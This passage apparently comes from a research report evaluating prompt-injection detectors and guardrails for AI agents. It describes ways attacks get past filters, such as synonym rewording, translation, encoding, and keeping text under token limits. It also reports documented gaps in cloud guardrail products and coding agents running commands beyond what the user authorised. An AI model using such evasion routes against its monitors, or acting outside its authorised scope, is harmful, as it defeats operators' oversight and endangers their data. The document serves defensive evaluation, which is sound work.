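PIGuard, a neural classifier, stopped every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adapted attacks succeeded against it. DataFilter, a language model trained to remove injected instructions, also lost much of its advantage against adapted attacks. Prompt Guard 2 was little better than no defence against either kind of attack.

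Adapted attacks sometimes succeeded less often than fixed ones. The difference was slight with no defence, but against another detector, PromptLocate, the success rate was 21.0% for adapted attacks and 43.8% for fixed ones. An attacker can use whichever works better, so an operator should judge each defence by the higher of the two success rates.

CAD, the researchers' own detector, examines each sentence in the context of the whole document and the user's request. It uses a neural model that represents text as a list of numbers called an embedding. A small classifier decides whether to remove each sentence based on the sentence's own embedding and how the combined embedding of the request and document changes when the sentence is taken out. The sentence "send the report to this address" might be expected in one document and suspicious in another, and the change in the combined embedding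 helps CAD distinguish the two.

Training CAD on reworded injections reduced the success of adapted attacks on AgentDojo to zero, with a modest drop in completed tasks. The training used simple paraphrases from a language model, not the stronger automated attacks in the test. However, CAD's original training data was based partly on examples from AgentDojo, which probably helped it there. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and unfamiliar tools, 8.6% of adapted attacks succeeded against the original CAD, and the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence.

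Progent, which restricts tool calls instead of classifying text, performed almost the same against adapted attacks as against fixed ones. This supports the argument that limits on an agent's powers depend less on an attacker's wording than text classifiers do. But on AgentDyn, Progent's strict limits prevented attacks largely by stopping the agent from doing useful work, and the agent completed only 6.7% of its tasks.

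Surface detectors are much easier to defeat with deliberate rewording. Munirathinam's alignment detector caught 19 of 20 direct attacks, but none after he replaced their key words with synonyms it didn't recognize. In another test, he took 20 injections out of long documents and shortened them below the style detector's 100-token minimum. The style detector caught none of them, but prompt-shield as a whole caught all 20 with its neural classifier switched on and 14 with it switched off. Those attacks still contained explicit override language and were designed to evade only the style detector, so the result doesn't show how prompt-shield would perform against somebody trying to evade all its detectors.

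More powerful adaptive attacks have also defeated stronger defences. Munirathinam cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the twelve published defences tested.

A defender can also adapt, for example by watching for repeated attempts. Prompt-shield has an optional tracker that lowers the detection threshold for any source whose texts repeatedly score just below it. In a test with a threshold of 0.70, ten texts from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The tracker then blocked an eleventh text from that source that scored 0.63, while a text with that score from another source still passed. This makes probing harder, but only if the operator can tell that the attempts come from the same source.

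*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat defence that checks both the prompt and the model's response. When the prompt check misses a jailbreak but the response check detects the harm, the system stores the prompt as an example. The system started with no examples, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of 90 adversarial prompts. It can learn only from attacks that the response check catches. With an agent, that check would have to happen before the action runs.

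### Translation

Translation, unlike rewording, can make surface statistics unusable. An English keyword list is useless against a request in Chinese, and the share of capital letters means nothing in Chinese, Arabic or Bangla, which have no capitals. Developers can cover other languages, but each one needs its own word list and thresholds.

Neural guards can recognise the same meaning in several languages, but not equally well in all of them. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translation changed more verdicts than rewording did for every guard whose verdicts changed at all. For the two purpose-built guards that rewording affected, translation had two to three times as large an effect, which implies roughly 4 to 10 percentage points. The guards' ranking stayed nearly the same, so a guard that did well in English usually remained one of the better choices.

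Translation can also increase false alarms. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on a related task, identifying fraudulent emails, in English and in translations into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The average false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 10.0% to 13.7% for GPT-4o, and from 24.1% to 43.3% for Grok-3. The set for each language contained 170 legitimate emails but only 9 fraudulent ones, so the results are weak evidence about missed attacks. Newer models may do better. A gate with similar error rates would interrupt people who work in Bangla far more often than people who work in English.

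Good multilingual scores can reflect the test data more than the detector. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a small neural guard for Russian and English that caught 88% of the attacks in an English injection set. But that set is a translation of a Russian set, at least 27.1% of which overlaps with the guard's training data. The Russian set also contains no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it.

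*MIPIAD* (2026) is closer to an agent's situation because it tests for injections in retrieved text, in English and Bangla. Its detector combines a neural model with word frequencies. However, the training and test examples come from the same templates, and the Bangla attacks are machine translations. The researchers acknowledge that translation may weaken the original instructions and add distinctive words that make detection easier. A detector could therefore score well by recognising machine translation.

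One possible remedy is to translate everything into one language before checking it, as *Sentra-Guard* (2025) does with chat prompts. The filter then needs training examples in only one language, but each check has to wait for a translation, and a translation error may hide a harmful request. Translation also does not solve the problem of rewording, because the same request can be translated in different words.

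Translation is the least documented of the three changes for agents. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik tested only English injections, and Munirathinam's held-out documents are also in English. There is very little evidence on how often an injection translated to evade a filter would get through and still make an agent act. Outgoing shell commands are less exposed to translation, but an agent can email confidential information in any language.

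### Encoding and normalisation

Filters differ more in how they handle encoded text than ordinary rewording. Chang and colleagues tested several filters on chat jailbreaks, including some in Base64, a common encoding that uses a limited set of characters. They counted an attack as detected if the filter flagged either the prompt or the model's response. Prompt Guard and OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the Base64 attacks, while Llama Guard 4 caught all of them.

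Llama Guard 4 caught only 49% of attacks that used a well-known role-play template in plain English, while Prompt Guard caught 100%. A filter's result on encoded attacks therefore doesn't predict its result on attacks in ordinary words. Llama Guard 4 may also have treated encoding itself as suspicious. The test couldn't show whether it would block harmless encoded text, because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and role-play requests.

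*Normalisation* converts different versions of a text to a standard form before the filter checks it. It works well on encoded text because decoding a known encoding recovers the original exactly. A filter that decodes first will therefore classify the encoded text the same way as the original, without any analysis of what the text means. This helps explain why *AgentTrust* missed fewer dangerous commands when it rewrote them first.

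Rewording cannot be reversed in this way. A normaliser would have to convert "DELETE EVERY BACKUP NOW!!!" and "please clear out every backup" to the same standard form. A table of synonyms could replace "clear out" with "delete", but the same replacement would distort "clear out some time for the backup meeting". Choosing correctly requires interpreting the sentence, which a surface filter is meant to avoid. Majhi and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since their word-frequency classifier apparently learned particular kinds of scrambling from examples but missed most attacks from unfamiliar collections.

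Normalisation has limits even for encoding. The filter must be able to decode the scheme used, and it may have to remove several layers. If the text is encrypted, as in Ball and colleagues' proof, the filter also needs a key that it may not be able to calculate. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its guard is weaker under strong obfuscation, although its developers built it partly to resist disguised attacks.

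Normalising a text can also destroy the features that a surface filter measures. Akinrele and Gowda lower-case each prompt and remove invisible characters and extra spaces before applying their pattern rules. This helps the patterns match, but it reduces the uppercase share of every text to zero. A system that uses both pattern rules and character counts should therefore match patterns in the normalised text and count characters in the original.

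Surface statistics can detect that a text is encoded, because a long string without spaces or ordinary words stands out. Akinrele and Gowda's rules include a pattern for such strings. But agents also handle harmless encoded data, such as images and security certificates, so blocking every encoded string would cause many false alarms. A better response is to decode the string and check the result, or escalate it if no known decoder works.

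### Scoring the sequence of actions

A filter can also look at the order of an agent's actions. Reading a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the company is the same sequence whether the request was in polite English, Bangla or Base64. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, apply methods from payment-fraud detection to such sequences. Their detector runs after the agent proposes an action and before the software carries it out.

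The detector uses 42 features in five groups. The prompt group includes prompt length, suspicious keywords and attempts to override instructions. The session group summarises earlier behaviour, such as retries and refused actions. The tool group identifies the proposed action, and the context group records whether untrusted or sensitive material is present. The sequence group tracks how risk builds up, with features such as the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool, whether a recipient or file is new, and the number of turns between a sensitive read and an external message.

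| Features used | F1 | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.57 | 62% |
| Session only | 0.74 | 86% |
| Tool only | 0.00 | 0% |
| Context only | 0.27 | 33% |
| Sequence only | 0.76 | 87% |
| All except prompt | 0.75 | 87% |
| All except sequence | 0.68 | 76% |
| All five groups | 0.81 | 94% |

The sequence features did much better than the prompt features, but removing the prompt features from the full detector still reduced the share of attacks blocked from 94% to 87%. Knowing only which tool the agent proposed to use was useless, which makes sense because sending an email is usually harmless and becomes suspicious only after certain other actions.

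The detector is also fast, taking 4.6 milliseconds on a CPU, compared with about 43 milliseconds on a GPU for classifiers that use a four-billion-parameter language model to represent the text. One of those classifiers read only the current prompt and any external content, and reached an F1 of 0.26. Another read the last three turns and reached 0.71, so giving a text classifier more of the conversation made up much of the difference.

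These results come from 12,000 synthetic interactions that Yu and colleagues generated from templates, and the design strongly favours sequence features. The four kinds of attack follow patterns such as reading a sensitive file and then emailing it, or moving gradually from low-risk to high-risk tools, and the sequence features measure the same patterns. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the single-prompt classifiers did badly because the corpus spreads the signs of an attack over several turns. They also report an F1 of 0.76 for the full detector in the main comparison but 0.81 in the feature comparison, and they don't explain the difference.

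The experiment also didn't test rewording, translation or encoding. These changes should have little effect on sequence features, which measure actions rather than descriptions of them. But an attacker who knows the detector could try to change the order or timing of the actions. That may be harder than rewording, since the agent still has to read a file before it can send the contents.

False alarms could be a more immediate problem. In the main comparison, the detector had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.66 on partial interaction histories. If about half of those histories belonged to attacks, its false-positive rate was roughly 7%, which would be far too high for most gates. Many legitimate tasks also involve reading a confidential document and sending it to someone new. A lawyer's agent that emails a contract to a first-time client takes the same steps as a thief's agent, and the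 detector would need to know who the client is to tell them apart.

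## What guardrail products are sold to do, and how they have tested

Most operators buy a guardrail from a cloud provider or rely on the checks that come with a coding agent, rather than building their own detectors. The best-known products use trained models instead of counting characters, but they may never check outgoing commands, or may miss many of the attacks they are sold to stop.

### What the cloud providers offer

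Microsoft's Prompt Shields screens text sent to a model. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* presents it as a guard against "direct and indirect threats", meaning attacks in a user's prompt and injections in documents. According to TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, a guide to using the service with TrueFoundry's software, it checks requests to the model but not responses. A tool call is part of a response, so in that setup Prompt Shields can't screen the commands an agent issues.

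Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails includes a filter for prompt attacks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines these attacks as a kind of user prompt. Its example of prompt injection is a bank customer who tells the assistant to ignore everything earlier and explain how to bake a pizza. The definition leaves out instructions hidden in a web page or email, which are a greater danger to an agent. Developers must tag the part of each prompt that came from the user. If they call a model through either of two standard interfaces without the tags, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks.

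Google's Model Armor inspects prompts, responses and several kinds of document. Google Cloud advertises that the product "can actively block actions based on security evaluations", but its *Model Armor overview* describes blocking prompts and responses and does not describe working out what a tool call would do. Operators can set Model Armor to log violations without blocking anything. Even in blocking mode, it only returns a verdict, which the software that called it has to enforce.

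| Product | Kind of filter | Text it checks | Languages | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | Trained classifier | User prompts and documents | Eight fully tested; others may work less well | 10,000 characters per request |
| Bedrock prompt-attack filter | Trained models | User prompts | Three in the Classic tier, over 60 in the Standard tier | Ignores untagged input in two interfaces |
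| Model Armor | Detector with three confidence levels | Prompts, responses and documents | Several | Checks each request separately; doesn't decode encoded text |

Microsoft and AWS both say their guardrails use models trained or tuned for particular languages, not character counts. Google doesn't explain in its overview how its injection detector works.

Guardrails' limited language coverage matters because an attacker can choose the language. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* listed eight languages in which the product had been trained and tested, and Microsoft's *Language support* still listed the same eight in 2026. Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls guardrails "ineffective" in unsupported languages. The Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish, and it was the default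 in June 2025, according to HKU SPACE's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), a repost of AWS's announcement. An operator who kept the default could therefore have a filter that supported only three of the dozens of languages the model could process.

The same announcement says the Standard tier copes better with typing errors and "manipulated inputs". AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* also calls it "more robust than Classic tier". This compares two AWS products without stating how many attacks either one misses, so the claim is best treated as untested. The Standard tier's support for code doesn't fill the gap for agents either. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) describes features such as keeping personal data out of code, which is a different task from deciding whether a command would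 delete the wrong database.

Some companies check only that a guardrail's prompt attack filter is switched on. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled* describes an automated control that checks whether an agent's guardrail is set to block prompt attacks at high sensitivity. The control doesn't measure how many attacks the filter catches.

Google is more open about what Model Armor can't do. The service doesn't decode text, but an operator can decode it before sending it to be checked. It also checks each request separately, which is much harder to make up for because some attacks are spread over several steps. A 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* also gave the injection detector a limit of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters. Agents often read documents longer than that. Beyond the limit, detection became less accurate, but the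 service returned no error to warn the operator.

Google's advice on thresholds also suits chatbots better than agents. It recommends starting injection detection at the high or medium setting to minimise false alarms. It reserves the most sensitive setting for cases where a miss would be critical, and warns that this setting may block many harmless requests. An agent that can delete files or move money is such a case, so its operator would have to accept the false alarms or find another safeguard. That choice is difficult without a local test, because Google describes the false-positive risk of its settings only as "very low", "moderate" or "high" and gives no percentages.

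### Independent tests of text filters

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found that character-level changes to prompt injections produced average miss rates of about 72% for Azure Prompt Shield and 20% for Protect AI v2, an open-source classifier. Both versions are now old. Protect AI released its model in April 2024, and the researchers finished notifying the companies in April 2025. Microsoft can update its hosted service without renaming it, so the 72% may no longer apply.

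Results were no better in Shah's later experiment with cloud logs, where Prompt Shields and Model Armor missed almost all of the hidden instructions. These were disguised and so harder to recognise than most injections, but a debugging agent has to read such logs. Mozilla.ai's guide *Azure Prompt Shields* calls the product a useful signal but "not a complete mitigation", which fits the evidence. A Microsoft customer story goes well beyond the evidence by presenting Prompt Shields as a way "to prevent any jailbreaking of the model". A single test of 32 instructions is too little to estimate Model Armor's general miss rate, but it is enough to reject any assumption that the product reliably protects agents from injections.

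NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is harder to judge because it is a framework in which the operator chooses the checks. It has offered simple checks based on a prompt's length, which is a surface statistic, and its perplexity, which uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is. NVIDIA also has a trained jailbreak classifier, which Hackett and colleagues describe as a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) applied to embeddings. In the earlier tests on agent actions, NeMo Guardrails' false-positive rates varied so widely that no single result can support a claim about the whole framework.

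*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 33 filters from 17 developers on chat prompts, and none of the three researchers sells guardrails. They made their own jailbreak set by rewriting each of 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests with a range of jailbreak techniques. They added three other jailbreak collections and two prompt-injection collections. The table shows results for three specialised detectors and for GPT-5.2 prompted to act as a judge. Lakera Guard is now sold as Check Point AI Guardrails, and Prompt Guard 2 is also part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit.

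| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged | Injections caught | Harmless prompts in the injection sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 52% | 31% | 58% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |

Lakera Guard's 82% false-positive rate depends partly on how a false positive is defined. Waibl and colleagues count a prompt as harmless if it wraps a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, in a jailbreak template. A vendor could reasonably reply that its product is meant to detect the template. But the template can't explain why Lakera Guard also flagged 20% of 300 plain, everyday requests in a separate test of content moderation.

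These detectors are trained models, but Waibl and colleagues suggest that many rely on surface features of attacks. The results for individual techniques support this. When the prompt used a scenario such as role play or a show of authority, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 69% of the harmful requests and 62% of the harmless ones, and Lakera Guard flagged 99% and 94%. Both products responded mostly to the scenario and barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

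Most filters missed harmful text drawn as ASCII art, and the median detection rate across 19 systems was 12%. LLM Guard caught all of the harmful examples but also flagged all of the harmless ones, while PIGuard caught 90% of the harmful examples and flagged 88% of the harmless ones. A program that counted punctuation could probably have done as well as these two. Neural detectors, though not designed to count characters, can therefore have the same weakness as surface filters.

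Prompt Guard 2's 58% detection rate for injections is the average of 94% on one collection of attacks and 23% on the other. It also caught none of the encoded jailbreaks and about 1% of those in languages with little training data. These results and the earlier tests, in which it missed most injections in documents and barely reduced successful attacks on agents, are strong evidence that it shouldn't be an agent's only protection. It could still be useful alongside other checks because it raises few false alarms on ordinary prompts.

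The injection results are somewhat biased towards specialised detectors, because Waibl and colleagues asked the general-purpose models whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. "Forget your instructions and write a poem", for example, is an injection but is harmless. The study also excluded agents, so it doesn't show how any of these products would perform on tool results or outgoing commands.

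### ILION and filters on proposed actions

In *ILION*, Chitan (2026) tested text filters on agents' actions. He built a benchmark of 380 scenarios, half of them attacks. Each scenario describes the agent's role, an incoming message and the action the agent proposes. The actions are written in ordinary English, such as a proposal to export customer records, rather than as real tool calls.

| Filter | Attacks blocked (of 190) | Harmless actions blocked (of 190) | F1 |
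|---|---|---|---|
| ILION | 152 | 15 | 0.85 |
| Lakera Guard | 167 | 56 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

Llama Guard 3 scored so low because Meta built it to find content such as hate speech and incitement to violence, and an order to export customer records contains neither. The score is good evidence against using a content filter to screen actions, but it doesn't show that Llama Guard 3 filters content badly. Its results on actions also vary, and it caught 40% of the dangerous shell commands in the main CARE test.

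Lakera Guard's F1 of 0.81 is only modestly better than the 0.67 that a filter blocking everything would score on this benchmark. Chitan also gave Lakera Guard the incoming message along with the proposed action, so the product may have flagged attack wording in the message without assessing the action.

ILION, which Chitan developed and has applied to patent, is the clearest example here of surface screening sold as a gate for agents. It looks for listed words in the description of the agent's role and in the proposed action, and turns each text into a list of 21 numbers for features such as reading, exporting and deleting. If r is the list for the role and a is the list for the action, ILION calculates

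drift = 1 − (r · a) / (|r| |a|),

and blocks the action if the drift is above 0.40. It also blocks an action that contains enough vocabulary from one of eight categories of attack. A third check measures how well the role and action match, but this "resonance" is just 1 minus the drift, so it adds a second threshold and no new information.

Suppose there are only three features: reading, analysing and exporting. An agent whose role is to read and analyse reports has the values (1, 1, 0). An action that reads a report and exports it has (1, 0, 1), so the drift is 0.50 and ILION blocks it. If the action uses a word for exporting that isn't on the list, its values are (1, 0, 0) and the drift falls to 0.29. ILION then allows the report to leave the company unless its attack vocabulary triggers a block.

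Chitan's claim that ILION outperforms the best commercial product goes beyond the evidence. ILION missed 38 attacks and Lakera Guard missed 23, so ILION's advantage comes entirely from fewer false alarms. Chitan also set ILION's thresholds using 20 similar scenarios, while the other products ran on default settings. Someone else would need to write the attacks before an operator could learn much from the result about how ILION handles new ones.

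### Command rules and automatic approval in coding agents

Coding agents also use surface screening, though mainly to allow commands rather than block them. In Claude Code, a user can create a rule that approves every shell command beginning with a given word. Such a rule is fairly safe for a code formatter, but for `python` it allows almost anything, because that command runs Python programs.

Such broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar interpreters. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

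Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts. It ignores permission rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, although Anthropic admits that its list of them will never be complete. The agent can read and search files without further checks. It can also edit files inside the project, since the user can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the neural classifier described earlier. Claude Code asks a person after three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, are blocked.

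The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway it toward approving an action, and hides tool results because they may contain prompt injections. A separate detector scans the tool results and adds a warning if it finds a likely attack, but it doesn't stop the text from reaching the agent.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. A code repository's own settings file can't switch on auto mode or turn off permission checks, so downloading a hostile project doesn't by itself loosen a user's permissions.

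Anthropic has published more error rates for its approval system than the cloud providers give in the documentation described above:

| Harmful actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions from employees' real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | 7% |

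These figures cover different actions and different versions of auto mode, so the lowest isn't the current miss rate. The first figure is probably the most relevant to accidents, but with only 52 actions the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

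Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped Anthropic find weaknesses by inserting attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set it had withheld. On the withheld set, auto mode caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

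### How auto mode compares with human approval

Anthropic's main claim is that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task, and the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

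This is convincing evidence that people get used to clicking "approve", but it probably exaggerates auto mode's advantage. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a filter that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate comes from a separate test of an earlier version.

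Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

Anthropic's strongest result is on prompt injection. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios were run ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode off and no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. These models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the test provides almost no evidence about how much protection auto mode adds.

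In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of the automatic review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figures may be out of date.

The 720 attempts, all unsuccessful, were also repetitions of just 72 scenarios. A result of 0 out of 72 is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of new scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not the systems in the test. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, responded that he would like "more independent confirmation".

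Weeks later, an independent researcher, Rehberger, published an attack that did work. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that it succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, and that two versions of a second attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. These samples are far too small to give a general success rate, and Rehberger was looking for an attack that worked, not testing typical ones. But one attack that works repeatedly is enough to show that Anthropic's result of zero doesn't mean immunity.

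Anthropic's narrower claim, that auto mode is safer than approving prompts out of habit, fits the available evidence. Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode eliminates risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Actions that nobody clearly authorised

Auto mode's verdict on a tool call can depend on whether the user asked for it. In *Ajar* (2026), researchers made Claude Code propose particular tool calls by putting an instruction in its system prompt, and auto mode blocked some of them. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. A surface filter would have given the same verdict on a call both times. Treating the user's words as authorisation is often right, but this depends on what those words authorise.

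An independent test suggests that approval systems are poor at judging this when the instruction is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 software-operations tasks to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks included cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files and branches. For each task, a reference answer defined which targets the agent was allowed to change.

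Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 outgoing commands that went beyond those limits (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). The checkers also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of permitted commands, respectively. Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted commands slightly more often than forbidden ones, although the differences weren't statistically significant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode, had similar results. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, auto mode approved most out-of-scope actions, and many that changed something never reached the classifier.

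These miss rates need careful interpretation because, for 132 of the 143 forbidden commands, neither the instruction nor any tool result stated the rule that the command broke. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of projects, and the reference answer allowed it to delete only that user's files. The instruction didn't mention ownership, so a human reviewer might have made the same mistake. Still, Anthropic tells its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and by that standard the classifier should have blocked more of these commands.

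Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each instruction stating its limits, such as which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. They sent the same recorded commands to each checker again, with and without the added sentence.

| Checker | Forbidden commands approved, original instruction | With limits stated | Permitted commands blocked, original instruction | With limits stated |
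|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a threshold usually can't achieve. Using a more capable model as the checker reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treated each refusal as a block, while false blocks on harmless tasks in a separate test rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

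The Claude Code results also show that a neural gate can give different verdicts on identical input. The gate missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden commands in three rounds of checking. A word counter's mistakes would have been the same in every round.

Some of the remaining errors occur because a checker can't see the information it needs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues tested several models on this problem using a common procedure. When the models were told the limits but couldn't see tool results, they approved 60% of forbidden job cancellations. When they could also see the tool results, they approved 4%. Anthropic had argued that its classifier rarely needs tool results and that hiding them protects it from injections. For this kind of task, hiding them greatly increases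 wrongful approvals, and a trusted lookup of the job's owner might work better than hiding or showing all tool results.

Codex had a different problem, because it rates authorisation and risk separately. In one round with the limits stated, it rated 30 medium-risk commands as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them. In nearly all of these cases, its explanation mentioned that the effects were small, limited or reversible. That reasoning might be acceptable for a scratch file, but a command with a small effect can still delete somebody else's work.

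Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the added sentences, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden command in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. The researchers took the limits from the reference answers, so every added sentence was complete and correct. They didn't test cases where a user forgets a rule or gets one wrong, and the instructions came from cooperative users, not attackers.

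## When a passed check becomes false assurance

A filter that misses many harmful commands is dangerous only when somebody removes another safeguard, gives an agent more power or reads its commands less carefully because the filter passed them. An operator can calculate how much of that reliance a pass justifies.

### What a pass is worth

Let π be the share of an agent's outgoing commands that are harmful, r the filter's recall and f its false-positive rate. The probability that a passed command is harmful is then

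P(harmful | passed) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The numerator is the share of all commands that are harmful and pass, and the denominator is the share of all commands that pass.

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, and the filter has a recall of 0.26 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. LightGBM had this recall on chat prompts from unfamiliar collections, but nobody has measured the classifier on commands, so the figure is only illustrative. The filter would miss about 7 of the 10 harmful commands and raise about 202 alarms, about 200 of them false.

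A passed command has a 0.076% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.1% before the check. The operator could truthfully report that over 99.9% of passed commands were harmless, but 99.9% would be harmless without the filter. The change in the odds of harm is a better measure of the filter because it doesn't depend on how rare harmful commands are. A pass multiplies those odds by (1 − r)/(1 − f), here 0.76, which lowers them by about a quarter. If r and f are equal, a pass doesn't change the odds.

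The gap between expected and actual misses measures false assurance. On a random split of familiar collections, LightGBM missed 4% of attacks. An operator who relied on that result would expect 0.4 harmful commands in 10,000 to pass. If the model actually missed 74% of attacks, 7.4 would pass, about 18 times as many.

Few operators know π. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 risk list from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), although recorded incidents are relatively few. Either attacks are rare or victims often fail to notice them. If only 1 command in 10,000 were harmful, the filter in the example would still raise about 200 false alarms, and only about 1 in every 770 alarms would flag a harmful command.

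### Replacing a person with a filter

Replacing a human reviewer with a filter makes the agent less safe if the reviewer catches a larger share of harmful commands (h) than the filter does (r). A reviewer who catches half of the 10 harmful commands lets 5 through, while the filter lets 7.4 through.

An operator may keep both, but the reviewer may then relax. Call the reviewer's new catch rate h′. If the reviewer and the filter make independent mistakes, together they miss (1 − r)(1 − h′) of the harmful commands, which beats the original reviewer alone only if

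h′ > (h − r) / (1 − r).

With h at 0.50 and r at 0.26, the threshold is 0.32. If the reviewer trusts the filter so much that they catch fewer than 32% of the harmful commands that reach them, adding the filter increases the number of harmful commands that run.

Showing the reviewer only the flagged commands is riskier still. A harmful command is then stopped only if the filter flags it and the reviewer catches it, so together they stop r × h, or 13%, of harmful commands. But the reviewer has only 202 commands to read instead of 10,000, which would be too many to read carefully.

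The comparison can also favour the filter. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so even a recall of 0.26 on the same commands would have been an improvement. But real users may be more careful than those testers, so an operator needs to measure h and r on the same commands before replacing human review with the filter. The measurement should also account for how much damage each command could do, because a person who approves small deletions may still stop one aimed at the production database.

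### Repeated attempts

Even a filter with high recall can mislead an operator who thinks only about a single attempt. If the miss rate is m and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. For 20 attempts at a 5% miss rate, this gives the 64% cited earlier.

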